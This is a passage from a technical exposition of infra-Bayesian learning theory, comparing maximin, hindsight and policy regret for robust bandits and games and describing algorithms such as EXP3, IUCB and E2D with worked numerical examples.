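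Offsets also allow more moderate behaviour than credal sets do. Suppose a learner can stake up to 1 at even odds. With a credal set, the lower expectation is proportional to the stake, so the learner stakes either everything or nothing. With the formula above, a 60% chance of winning under p, and η = 1, its best stake is about 0.20.

### Why assume the worst?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has objected that the theory does not require worst-case reasoning within a law. As far as Shah could tell, best-case reasoning would give the same results if the rest of the framework changed to match. People's risk aversion, the obvious justification for worst-case reasoning, looks quite different from planning for the worst, and the results do not seem to depend on it. Shah suggested that the important step might simply be to stop averaging over what the learner cannot predict, in which case many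 other rules could work as well.

Kosoy replied that only the worst case provides guarantees. If the true environment belongs to a law, a policy's actual expected reward is at least its lower expectation under that law. A learner that discovers which law holds can therefore secure the law's maximin value, however the environment behaves within that law. A learner that assumes the best within each law has no such guarantee. In the three-arm example, it would pick A and expect 0.69, but it might earn as little as 0.35.

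This reply works for someone who wants a guaranteed minimum, but securing that minimum can mean giving up a larger possible gain. If law 1 were certain, a pessimist would pick B, which guarantees 0.6, over A, which gives between 0.5 and 0.9. The pessimist would give up a possible gain of 0.3 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1, even though the law doesn't imply that the low end of A's range is likely.

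Kosoy also appeals to an unpublished theorem about what kinds of guarantee the rule can express. The theorem concerns a learner that is given a series of increasingly strict requirements, each of which sets a minimum expected reward for each possible environment, and wants to meet the strictest one it can. According to the theorem, under mild assumptions there is a law for which maximizing the lower expectation achieves exactly this. The minimum can be high in environments the designer considers normal and low in strange ones. Kosoy adds that minimizing the largest regret also reduces to maximin if laws may depend on the reward function. If the theorem is right, choosing maximin restricts the designer less than it seems to, but the designer still has to decide which guarantees are worth having.

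Shah also worried that someone could pick a set of pairs merely to rationalize cautious behaviour, whereas beliefs ought to reflect facts. Kosoy's answer is straightforward for a credal set, because the set amounts to a claim that the true distribution is inside it. A set of pairs with offsets amounts to a graded claim, in which the guaranteed reward depends on the true distribution. In the formula with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the true distribution is q, the expected reward is at least the computed value minus KL(q, p)/η. For the coin with η = 1, the computed value is 0.38. If the true chance of receiving 1 is 27%, the guarantee falls by 0.11 to 0.27, which is exactly the learner's expected reward.

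### Why give laws a prior?

An infra-Bayesian learner with only one law may have nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues tested a bandit in which arm 1's chance of paying 1 could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 in each round, and arm 2's anything from 0.4 to 0.8. Their learner always plays arm 2, which guarantees an average of 0.4. It would keep playing arm 2 even if arm 1 paid more for a thousand rounds, because the law allows arm 1 to get worse at any time. They describe this as correct behaviour under Knightian uncertainty. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also start with arm 2, but some other priors would favour arm 1.

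A prior over several laws lets the learner bet on regularities it isn't sure exist. Shah gave an example in which half the bits in a sequence come from an agent that seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. If the learner's only law expressed total ignorance about those bits, it would never bet on them. Suppose it adds a second law, under which each such bit is 1 with a probability of at least 0.6, whatever came before. If the learner can make only a single one-unit bet, at even odds, that one of these bits will be 1, it expects to gain at least 0.2 units under the second law but could lose the whole unit under the first. It should therefore bet only if the second law has a prior weight above 5/6.

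If there are 5,000 such bits, the learner can experiment by betting on 1 every time and stopping for good if it is ever 10 behind. Under the law of total ignorance, the worst outcome is a loss of 10. Under the second law, the learner has less than a 2% chance of ever falling that far behind, and its expected winnings are at least about 980. This policy therefore beats never betting if the second law's prior weight is more than about 1%.

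Without a prior, the learner would take the worst case over both laws together. Total ignorance already allows every sequence, so adding the second law would change nothing and the learner would never bet. A law that guarantees a reward of 0 for every policy would be even more harmful, because the worst case over all laws would then be 0 for every policy and the learner would have no reason to prefer one to another. With a prior, such a law adds the same constant to every policy's value, so it doesn't affect which policy the learner prefers.

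Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows how a prior can hurt or help a learner. One of two arms usually gave a higher reward, but in risky worlds it had a small chance of giving −1,000. The Bayesian learner assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian learner assumed the worst about whether the world was safe or risky, but used ordinary probabilities for everything else. The Bayesian figures below are for a learner that always plays the arm with the highest expected reward.

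| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Bayesian's median regret | Infra-Bayesian's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Leaving out the prior protected the learner when the prior would have been badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, however, the learner without a prior lost about as much as it could by playing the worse arm, since each such choice added only 0.4 to its regret and its median regret equaled 99 such choices. The infra-Bayesian rule does not specify which uncertainties to average over and which to treat with pessimism, so the learner has to decide.

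Infra-Bayesian rules assign probabilities to laws but not within a law, which may seem inconsistent. Kosoy responds by starting from an ideal prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too complex to compute. One can replace each hypothesis with a law that the learner can compute and whose set contains that hypothesis. The weights carry over, giving a prior over laws. Even if the full truth is too complicated for the learner to represent, this prior may still include a law that describes part of it correctly.

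These prior weights work more like the prior weights in Hedge than like probabilities that a law is true, because laws can overlap. In the betting example, the law of total ignorance is true in every world, but its weight can be well below one. Kosoy describes the prior as a way to demand good performance under every law while demanding less under complex ones, which take longer to learn. The earlier 1/q bound on a Bayesian learner's regret also holds here, with regret replaced by the gap between a law's maximin value and the lower expectation of the learner's policy.

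A learner can also do without the prior and still learn which law holds. Kosoy and Pathak let an adversary choose the true law from a known class, and require the learner to have low regret whichever law the adversary chooses.

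## Should a learner be judged by hindsight or by a guaranteed value?

Kosoy and Pathak do not compare the learner with the arm that happened to do best. They compare it with what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true law. If V is that law's maximin value, the maximin regret over T rounds is

Maximin regret = TV − E[Σₜ rₜ],

where rₜ is the reward the learner earns in round t. Nature (the adversary) may choose any distributions that the law allows.

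The hindsight benchmark rises if some arm yields more than the law guarantees, but the maximin benchmark stays at TV, so maximin regret can be far below zero.

### From hindsight regret to maximin regret

With finitely many arms and no lasting state, a learner with low hindsight regret also has low maximin regret. But the two can be hard to compare. In a footnote, Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that hindsight is not well defined in its game, because nature chooses an outcome only for the arm the learner plays.

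We can fill in the missing outcomes by supposing that Nature draws an outcome for every arm at the start of each round and shows the learner only the outcome of the arm it chooses. This is possible because Nature's strategy specifies a distribution for every arm after every history. The learner's experience doesn't change, but there is now a full table of rewards, filled in row by row as an adaptive opponent would fill it.

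Let a be the maximin arm, the one with the highest lower expectation. Whatever has happened so far, nature must draw arm a's outcome from a distribution in its credal set, so the arm's expected reward in the next round is at least V. Over T rounds, its expected total is at least TV. If the learner's pseudo-regret is at most R, then

E[Σₜ rₜ] ≥ E[Σₜ rₜ(a)] − R ≥ TV − R,

and its maximin regret is at most R. The proof needs only pseudo-regret, which is what EXP3's bound covers against adaptive opponents. EXP3 thus meets the infra-Bayesian standard in this setting without being given any laws.

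The argument is older than infra-Bayesianism. Auer and colleagues used it in 2002 for matrix games, in which one player chooses a row while the other chooses a column, and the corresponding entry is the row player's reward. They showed that a row player who knows only the number of rows and the range of the entries can earn nearly the value of the game per round. The bound does not depend on the number of columns.

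In a matrix game, the row player can often guarantee more by randomizing, because the opponent moves without seeing the row. The best mixture of rows then guarantees a higher value, called the value of the game, than the best single row does. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* that regret against the single-row value never exceeds regret against the value of the game, which never exceeds hindsight regret.

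### An example with two arms

Suppose arm 1's probability of giving a reward of 1 can be anything from 0.2 to 0.9 in each round, and arm 2's can be anything from 0.5 to 0.6. The maximin value is 0.5, the expected reward per round that arm 2 guarantees. The game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the probabilities happen to stay at 0.9 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2 throughout.

| Learner | Expected reward | Maximin regret | Expected hindsight regret | Expected reward guaranteed by the law |
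|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays arm 2 | 500 | 0 | 400 | 500 |
| EXP3 | at least 847 | at most −347 | at most about 53 | at least 447 |

Always playing arm 2 is perfect by the maximin standard but poor by the hindsight standard, so meeting the first does not imply meeting the second. EXP3 may do slightly worse than always playing arm 2 in the worst case the law allows, but it risks at most about 53 units of expected reward for a chance to gain at least 347. It also doesn't require knowledge of the law, whereas always playing arm 2 requires knowing that this arm is safe.

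### Adding sharper laws

Maximin regret is a stricter standard when the class of laws is richer. Suppose the class also contains a law under which arm 1 pays with probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and arm 2 with probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The actual probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.5, so both laws are true. The new law has a maximin value of 0.8, so the learner that always plays arm 2 now has a maximin regret of 300. If the class contains a law that fixes the probabilities at exactly 0.9 and 0.5, the learner's maximin regret is 400, the same as its hindsight regret.

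Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, draw the general conclusion that an algorithm with low regret under every law in the class earns an average reward close to or above the highest maximin value of any true law. It therefore takes advantage of an environment that is less hostile than the broadest law allows, provided the class contains a law that describes the environment more precisely. With two arms, EXP3's bound of 53 applies to all these laws at once.

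Sharper laws do not always close the gap. Suppose arm 1 follows a fixed schedule, giving a reward of 1 in nine rounds out of every ten and 0 in the tenth. Its total over 1,000 rounds is still 900. But its probability of giving a reward is 0 in every tenth round, so any true law that treats all rounds alike must allow a reward probability of 0 for arm 1, and cannot guarantee more than arm 2 does. A law about whole histories could state that arm 1 gives a reward in 90% of rounds, but that class of laws would be harder to learn.

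Maximin regret also depends on how the designer divides the uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian learner's policy has no maximin regret against the single credal set formed by averaging the learner's laws, even if it does badly under one of those laws. A claim of low maximin regret therefore means little unless the reader knows which laws are in the class.

### Infinitely many arms

If a learner with few arms can meet both standards, there seems little reason to settle for the weaker one, a guaranteed value. But hindsight regret can be impossible to control when there are infinitely many arms and similar arms need not give similar rewards.

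In an example from Kosoy's paper, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. One road leads from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another leads from the neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The reward is minus the total time drivers wait at red lights. Each law fixes the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of leisure trips, but not how those trips divide between the beach and the cinema. That split may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves.

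Drivers might divide conveniently at one exact setting of the lights and in the worst way at every other setting. The best setting in hindsight would be much better than the rest, but a learner choosing from a continuum of settings would have no realistic chance of finding it, so its hindsight regret would grow in proportion to the number of days.

The guaranteed value is much easier to work out. In the worst case, all the leisure traffic takes whichever road has the worse red lights, so at least one optimal setting treats the two intersections alike. To find it, the learner needs to know only the expected traffic on the third road and the expected number of leisure trips. Kosoy proves that a learner can achieve regret of order √T here, up to logarithmic factors, and describes the weaker benchmark as the "price" of the weaker assumptions.

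### Opponents that react

As noted earlier, hindsight regret ignores how an opponent would have reacted to other choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed to compare the learner with what would really have happened if it had played one arm throughout. If ℓₜ depends on all the arms played up to round t, then

Policy regret = E[Σₜ ℓₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ)] − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i, …, i).

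A learner can have low hindsight regret because its own actions raise the losses of the arms it is compared with. Suppose the opponent responds to a certain arm by setting every loss in the next round to 1. A learner that always plays this arm loses 1 in almost every round, but so does every other arm. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the opponent simulates EXP3 and sets each arm's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. EXP3's probabilities approach the uniform distribution, so with K arms it loses about 1/K per round. A player that stuck to one arm would lose far less, because the simulated EXP3 would learn to avoid that arm and its loss would fall towards zero.

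As the earlier opponents whose losses depended on the learner's first choice showed, no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. The problem becomes manageable if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues divide the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ > m. The learner plays one arm throughout each batch and gives an ordinary bandit algorithm only the batch's average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent's losses are the same as if the learner had played that arm from the start. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

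τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the regret caused by the opponent's memory but give the algorithm fewer rounds to learn from. When R(J) is of order √J, the best τ is of order T^(1/3), and the bound is of order T^(2/3). With two arms, a million rounds, m = 1 and τ = 100, EXP3's policy regret bound is about 26,750, compared with a pseudo-regret bound of 1,665.

The guaranteed value V means the same thing whether or not nature reacts to the learner. In a robust bandit, the maximin arm has an expected reward of at least V in every round after any history, so always playing it would have earned at least TV in expectation over T rounds, however nature responded. Maximin regret is therefore never larger than policy regret. EXP3 keeps maximin regret low even against opponents that force high policy regret, but V may also be low if the law allows such opponents.

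### Games with states

In a Markov game, the players' actions determine both the reward and the next state. Suppose the game consists of N episodes of H steps each, and every episode starts afresh. The learner could treat each of its policies as an arm and run EXP3. A bound on hindsight regret would still imply a bound on maximin regret, but the number of policies grows exponentially with H.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that no cleverer algorithm can avoid this difficulty if the learner does not see the opponent's actions. For some game with at most two states and two learner actions per step, every learner's hindsight regret is at least of order

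min(√(2^H × N), N).

The construction works like a combination lock with H hidden binary digits. At each step the learner is in state 0 or state 1. The correct action is that step's hidden digit in state 0 and the opposite digit in state 1. The learner stays on the path to the reward only while its actions are correct. The opponent randomly relabels the path in every episode, so the sequence of states looks like coin tosses whether or not the learner is still on it. The only useful feedback is the reward at the end, which requires every action to be correct. With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, so the problem is as hard as a bandit with a million arms. One fixed policy would open the lock every time, but a learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, N, until it has played about a million of them.

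The opponent also controls the transitions and rewards, so it could withhold all reward. The guaranteed value is therefore low and easy to match. Tian and colleagues use this benchmark instead, and give an algorithm whose regret against it grows more slowly than N.

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, proved that an exponential lower bound also holds when the learner sees the opponent's actions, even if the opponent follows a single fixed policy that depends on the history of the episode. Hindsight regret of order √N becomes possible if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, which few real opponents would do, and the benchmark includes only policies that depend on the current state and step.

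Policy regret is no easier to keep low in these games. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) report that it can scale with the exponential number of policies even if the opponent has a short memory and a fixed response rule. They obtain regret of order √N by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies.

Appel and Kosoy cite the lower bound of Tian and colleagues as a reason to use maximin regret. But maximin regret cannot help if the learner can get stuck in a state forever. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers two environments in which the first move leads permanently to either Heaven, with minimal loss, or Hell, with maximal loss. The move that leads to Heaven in one environment leads to Hell in the other. No policy has low regret in both, and infra-Bayesianism does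 not try to solve this problem.

### Turning minimax regret into maximin

A designer who likes regret could use it in the decision rule itself, and choose the policy whose largest regret over a set of environments is smallest. Kosoy's claim, mentioned earlier, is that this rule reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the reward function. The derivation is short. Let U(π, e) be the expected reward of policy π in environment e, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let U\*(e) be the highest expected reward that any policy achieves there. Then

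min over π of max over e of (U\*(e) − U(π, e)) = 1 − max over π of min over e of (U(π, e) + 1 − U\*(e)).

The right-hand side contains an ordinary maximin problem in which each environment has an offset of 1 − U\*(e), like the offset b in an infra-Bayesian pair (m, b). The offset is large where even the best policy earns little, so an environment no longer dominates the choice of policy just because its rewards are low.

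Hindsight regret fits the same pattern. If we treat each reward table as an environment and give it an offset equal to T minus the best arm's total reward, the maximin policy for this set of pairs is the minimax-regret learner. The maximin rule can reproduce the hindsight standard if the designer includes the benchmark in the hypothesis.

This makes the hypothesis depend on more than the environment. A learner that acquires a new goal has to change its offsets, even if it has learned nothing new about the world. The designer also has to work out the best achievable reward in every environment, which may be impossible for the environments that were too complex to model.

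The offsets even depend on which options are available. Suppose nature has two possible settings, and the learner must pick one arm outright.

| Arm | Expected reward in setting 1 | Expected reward in setting 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret without arm 3 | Largest regret with arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.35** | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.5** | 0.40 | **0.40** |
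| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0.90 |

With only the first two arms, minimax regret selects arm 1. Adding arm 3 changes the choice to arm 2, although the learner would never pick arm 3. Arm 3 raises the best achievable reward in setting 2 from 0.6 to 0.8, which lowers that setting's offset from 0.4 to 0.2. Maximin selects arm 2 in both cases.

Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Minimax regret violates a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single preference order can represent choices that violate this principle, whereas one can always represent maximin choices. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that any rule based on regrets has the same defect unless it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some probabilities over the scenarios.

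That exception matters for infra-Bayesianism. If a learner averages over laws with a prior, subtracting each law's maximin value lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. If the learner minimizes its largest maximin regret over a class of laws, the subtraction can change the ranking, and adding an arm can change the learner's choice, as in the table. Robust-bandit guarantees that hold for every law use maximin within each law but regret to compare laws.

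Researchers disagree about how serious this defect is. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) argues that it is not a good reason to reject minimax regret, because a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) replaces the principle with a weaker one, roughly that adding options should not matter if none of them improves on the best existing option in any state. Arm 3 improves on the best existing option in setting 2, so the weaker principle allows the reversal in the table. This seems reasonable if the learner cares about missed opportunities, since arm 3 creates one.

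The preference for maximin was partly a matter of convenience. An early post in the research programme that led to infra-Bayesianism, *minimax forecasting*, dropped an earlier proposal to use minimax regret because maximin's mathematics was considerably simpler.

### The case for each standard

A learner that aims only for a guaranteed value can miss out on wins, as a rock-paper-scissors example from Liu and colleagues shows. The opponent plays rock for the first half of 1,000 games and paper for the second. Always playing paper would win 500 games and draw the rest. The equilibrium strategy, which picks each move with equal probability, guarantees an average score of zero and earns no more than that here. Hedge would have at least 453 more wins than losses in expectation. Leonard Savage made a related complaint in 1951, calling maximin "ultrapessimistic". *Econometrics For Decision Making*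 adds that a learner following the rule can ignore the data altogether, as the one that always plays arm 2 does.

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, use the same game to argue for the guaranteed value. They show that an opponent can force hindsight regret of order √T on a low-regret learner while itself losing an amount proportional to T. In their analogy, a firm that could have had half the market gives its rival three quarters of it to make the rival regret not having taken more. A firm that cares about its own profits would not do this. They also object that the hindsight benchmark depends on the opponent's play, whereas the value of the game is fixed.

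A lower benchmark can also be easier to reach. Ito and colleagues show that when randomizing raises the guaranteed value, regret against the best single action can stay below a constant forever. If a learner's hindsight regret is at most 8√(KT) + 2, and randomizing raises the value by Δ per round, its regret against the single-action value is at most

8√(KT) + 2 − ΔT ≤ 16K/Δ + 2.

In rock-paper-scissors with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, Δ is 1 and the bound is 50, however long the game lasts. But the benchmark here is a loss in every round, so the value of the game is a more meaningful target. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, proved that regret against this value can grow as slowly as (ln T)² in any fixed finite game if the learner sees the opponent's actions. If it does not see them, regret of order √T is unavoidable in general.

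The argument from self-interested opponents is weaker for infra-Bayesianism than for competing firms. Kosoy describes the adversary mainly as a metaphor for aspects of the world that are hard to model. Traffic and disease aren't trying to minimize a learner's reward, so a learner that aims only for its guaranteed value may miss out on much more. When there are few arms and no lasting state, hindsight regret is the better standard, because a learner that meets it benefits from favourable conditions and still gets the maximin guarantee. No learner can meet that standard in the traffic example or the combination lock, so the designer can demand more than the guaranteed value only by adding sharper laws that the learner can still learn.

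## How fast can a learner approach the guaranteed value?

With only a few arms, a learner can use EXP3 to keep its maximin regret below √(2TK ln K) without knowing any laws. With a continuum of arms, this bound is infinite, so the learner has to use what it knows about the laws to infer from one arm's outcomes how other arms would behave. In a robust bandit, the learner knows a class of laws that includes the true one, but not which law is true.

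In the traffic-light example, an arm is a list of four durations and the outcome is the number of trips on each road. Each law consists of two equations, one for the expected traffic on the crossing road and one for the expected total of leisure trips.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* uses this example to show where both older theories fail. The theory of random losses needs each arm to have a fixed average reward, but the split of leisure trips can change from day to day. Adversarial theory allows such changes but fails when similar settings can give dissimilar rewards. The two equations allow both the daily changes and the dissimilar rewards, and are still simple enough to learn.

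### Optimism about laws

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), adapts optimism in the face of uncertainty, a principle from the theory of random losses. The learner acts as if the most favourable hypothesis that fits the data were true.

To see why this works, suppose there is no noise and the equations are linear in Z unknown parameters. In each round, the learner finds the law with the highest maximin value among those it has not ruled out, and plays that law's maximin arm. The true law is never ruled out, so the chosen law's value is at least V, the true law's maximin value. If the reward reaches the chosen law's value, the learner has no regret in that round. If the reward falls short, the outcome violates the chosen law, because every outcome that law allows gives a reward of at least that value. The outcome then gives a linear equation that the true law satisfies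 and the chosen law does not. The remaining laws lie in a space at least one dimension smaller, so the reward can fall short at most Z times.

The learner may never identify the true law. A false law can remain a candidate forever, but only if its arm keeps yielding at least that law's value.

Real outcomes are noisy, so IUCB works with averages:

1. Choose the law with the highest maximin value among those still in the set.
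2. Play its maximin arm repeatedly and average the outcomes.
3. Stop when the average is precise enough to shrink the set's width in some direction by a factor of at least 2(Z + 1).
4. Remove the laws that conflict with the average by more than the margin for sampling error, and return to step 1.

Nature may change the outcome distribution every round, but the expected outcome satisfies the same equations while the arm stays the same. After τ rounds, the average outcome therefore typically satisfies them to within about 1/√τ. In the traffic example, the learner initially acts as if there were almost no traffic. It soon corrects this using the counts, which provide information about both unknown numbers under any light settings.

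IUCB never randomizes its choice of arm and relies on optimism about laws instead. Every deterministic learner has large hindsight regret against an opponent that puts the loss on whichever arm the learner is about to choose. However, a law that allowed this behaviour would have to allow a reward of 0 for every arm, so its maximin value would be 0 and the learner would have no maximin regret. EXP3 also needs random draws to estimate the losses of arms it did not play, whereas IUCB uses the equations for this. Kosoy still requires the guarantee to hold against every strategy nature might use, as in adversarial bandit theory.

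### The geometry of the bound

Before a cycle of τ rounds ends, the set's width is at most of order Z/√τ in the direction that the current arm tests. The learner's regret per round is roughly proportional to this width, so the whole cycle adds regret of order Z√τ. Each cycle also reduces the volume of the set by a constant factor. Once the set is thinner than about 1/√T in some direction, the learner can ignore that direction. The number of cycles J is therefore at most of order Z² ln T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of √τ over all cycles is at most √(JT), so the regret is of order √T up to logarithms. The full bound is of order

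(R/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T,

apart from logarithms and a term that barely grows with T. Here W is the number of equations in a law, and R and S describe the geometry of the class.

The parameter S measures how steeply the set of solutions to the equations meets the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and the law confines the expected outcome to a horizontal line across it. If the line passes through the centre, moving it up by 0.01 shortens each half of the chord from 1 to 0.99995. If the line is at height 0.99, the same shift shortens each half from 0.14 to 0. Near the edge, a small error in the learner's estimate of the line therefore causes a large error in the worst-case reward. In this example S is half the chord's length, which is 1 for the central line and 0.14 for the one near the edge. Kosoy calls S a sine because it generalizes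 the sine of the angle at which the line meets the boundary.

R is a generalized condition number, which is large when some arms give far less information about the law than others. In the longer thesis version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy uses an example to show that R has to appear in the bound. Each arm and each law in the example is a direction in the plane. An arm's outcomes look almost the same under every law unless the arm is nearly perpendicular to the true law's direction, and only such an arm secures a good reward. The range of such arms narrows as R grows. If R is of order T^(3/2), the learner cannot find one in time, and its regret is proportional to T.

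Ordinary linear bandits, in which each arm's expected reward is a linear function of its features, have S = 1 and R ≤ 2. S is also 1 when the equations fix conditional probabilities one after another. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's drug doses every month. There are three symptoms. Known formulas with five unknown numbers give the probability of the first symptom, and the probability of the third given the other two, while the second may behave in any way. Here S is 1, R is at most 12, Z is 10 and W is 5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the factor in front of √T is about 4,600, so the bound improves on the trivial one (the number of months times the range of the reward) only after millions of months.

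Regret can grow much more slowly when the laws are well separated. Suppose that whenever a bad arm is optimal under an overoptimistic law, that law's equations for the arm are clearly incompatible with the true ones. The learner then discovers its mistake quickly, and the thesis proves a regret bound of order ln T.

### Equalities and inequalities

IUCB requires laws to be equations, and this requirement matters. Suppose arms and laws are both points on the unit sphere in D dimensions. Consider one version of the problem in which the expected reward of arm a under law h is exactly ⟨h, a⟩, and another in which it is at least ⟨h, a⟩. In both versions the maximin value is 1, and the learner secures it by playing a = h.

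If the laws are equalities and there is no noise, playing D independent arms gives D linear equations, which determine h. If the laws are inequalities, nature can give a reward of 0.99 for every arm whose guaranteed reward is at most 0.99. This reward rules out only the laws with ⟨h, a⟩ above 0.99, which form a small cap around the chosen arm a. In three dimensions, the cap covers 0.5% of the sphere, so the learner may need to try at least 200 arms. In ten dimensions, it may need to try about 350 million.

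The learner loses only 0.01 per round while it searches, but nature can choose this shortfall, ε, based on the number of rounds, T. The learner can cover the sphere with T caps of height ε only if ε is at least of order T^(−2/(D−1)), so nature can force regret of order εT = T^((D−3)/(D−1)). In ten dimensions the regret is of order T^(7/9), and the exponent approaches 1 as D grows.

The thesis proves a lower bound of this order for a related family of equality laws that almost touch the edge of the outcome set, where S is close to 0. These laws become inequalities in the limit. S must therefore appear in the bound, and Kosoy could not simply extend the theorem to arbitrary credal sets.

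### Trading regret for information

Appel and Kosoy's theory for general classes of laws builds on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced in 2021 for problems where each arm has a fixed outcome distribution. Like the information ratio, the coefficient compares the regret a learner risks with the information it gains.

Let M̄ be the learner's current estimate of each arm's outcome distribution, V_M the maximin value of law M, and p the distribution from which the learner draws its arm. The coefficient is

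min over p of max over M of (V_M − E[reward under M̄] − γ E[d²]),

where d is the Hellinger distance from the estimate to law M's credal set for the chosen arm, and γ > 0 is the value of a unit of information. A law contributes a lot to the coefficient only if it would mean high regret and the learner's choices would do little to test it.

Suppose arm 1 gives reward 1 with probability 1/2. Arm 2 gives reward 1 with probability at least 0.6 under law A and at least 0.4 under law B. The learner's estimate for arm 2 is 0.4. Always playing arm 2 would lose 0.1 per round by that estimate, but if the learner only plays arm 1, it never finds out whether it is missing the 0.6 guaranteed by law A. With γ = 10, the best compromise is to play arm 2 about half the time, which gives a coefficient of about 0.05. With γ = 100, playing arm 2 in 5% of rounds is enough, and the coefficient falls to 0.005.

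The distance d has to be one-sided. It is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the law's credal set, even if the set also contains very different distributions. An estimate of 0.7 for arm 2 fits both laws, and if 0.7 is correct, both laws are true. A symmetric distance between law B and the estimate would be positive because law B also allows 0.4. The learner would then expect evidence against law B that never arrives.

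In each round of Appel and Kosoy's algorithm, called E2D (estimations to decisions), the learner updates its estimate and draws an arm from the best p. E2D does randomize, but only to balance regret against information, not to hide its choice from nature. If β is the estimates' total squared distance from the true law, and α is the total amount by which they overstate the learner's reward, the regret is at most about

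2(T × coefficient + γβ) + α,

for the best γ and the worst possible estimate M̄. In the two-arm example, the coefficient is about 0.5/γ, so a γ of order √T gives regret of order √T if β stays small.

### A prediction market for laws

With credal sets, unlike in the theory for fixed distributions, an accurate estimate may still predict rewards inaccurately. If an arm guarantees 0.7 and actually yields 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits the true law perfectly but overstates the reward in every round. The estimator therefore has to control both β and α.

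Appel and Kosoy's estimator imitates a prediction market, an idea taken partly from work by Garrabrant and others (2017) on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Each law has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the learner's estimate. If the odds lie outside a law's credal set, its bettor bets on the distribution in the set closest to the odds. Another bettor, the pessimist, always bets that the reward will be lower than the odds imply.

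For example, suppose the market puts the probability of a reward at 0.4 and a law requires at least 0.6. The law's bettor multiplies its wealth by 1.24 if the reward arrives and by 0.84 if it doesn't. This bet is fair at the market's odds, but if the true probability is 0.6, the expected gain is 8%.

The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can keep profiting, because its wealth would eventually exceed the total. The true law's bettor would profit if the estimates stayed far from that law, and the pessimist would profit if they stayed too optimistic, so both errors are limited. With N laws, β is at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, while α is of order √T. For 1,000 laws and 99% confidence, β is at most about 12, however many rounds there are.

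The bettors' wealth resembles the weights in Hedge or Bayes' rule, and β has nearly the same bound as the total error of Bayesian forecasts. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the ratio of its probability for the outcome to the market's. The market instead multiplies by the square root of this ratio, plus a small correction that makes the bet fair. The resulting estimate is an ordinary probability distribution for each arm, even though the laws are sets.

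For infinite classes, Appel and Kosoy cover the class with finitely many laws and enlarge each credal set slightly, so that one enlarged law can contain the true distributions for many neighbouring laws. A hypothesis consisting of a single distribution cannot be enlarged in this way.

### What the bounds settle

Let ε² = β/T be the average squared error of the estimates. In many problems, the per-round trade-off shrinks as a power of ε when γ is the best choice for this error. If we ignore the contribution of estimation, the theory gives the following limits on the smallest regret a learner can guarantee.

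| The trade-off shrinks as | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds do not match, so the exact rate is still open. They still imply that no learner can guarantee regret of order T^q for any q < 1 if the trade-off shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. If the trade-off shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the learner can estimate the laws well enough, E2D achieves regret of order T^q for some q < 1.

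For linear robust bandits with finitely many possible outcomes, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order

Z(1/S + 1)R√(WT)

up to logarithms, so regret grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square. In the medical example, this lowers the factor in front of √T from about 4,600 to about 540.

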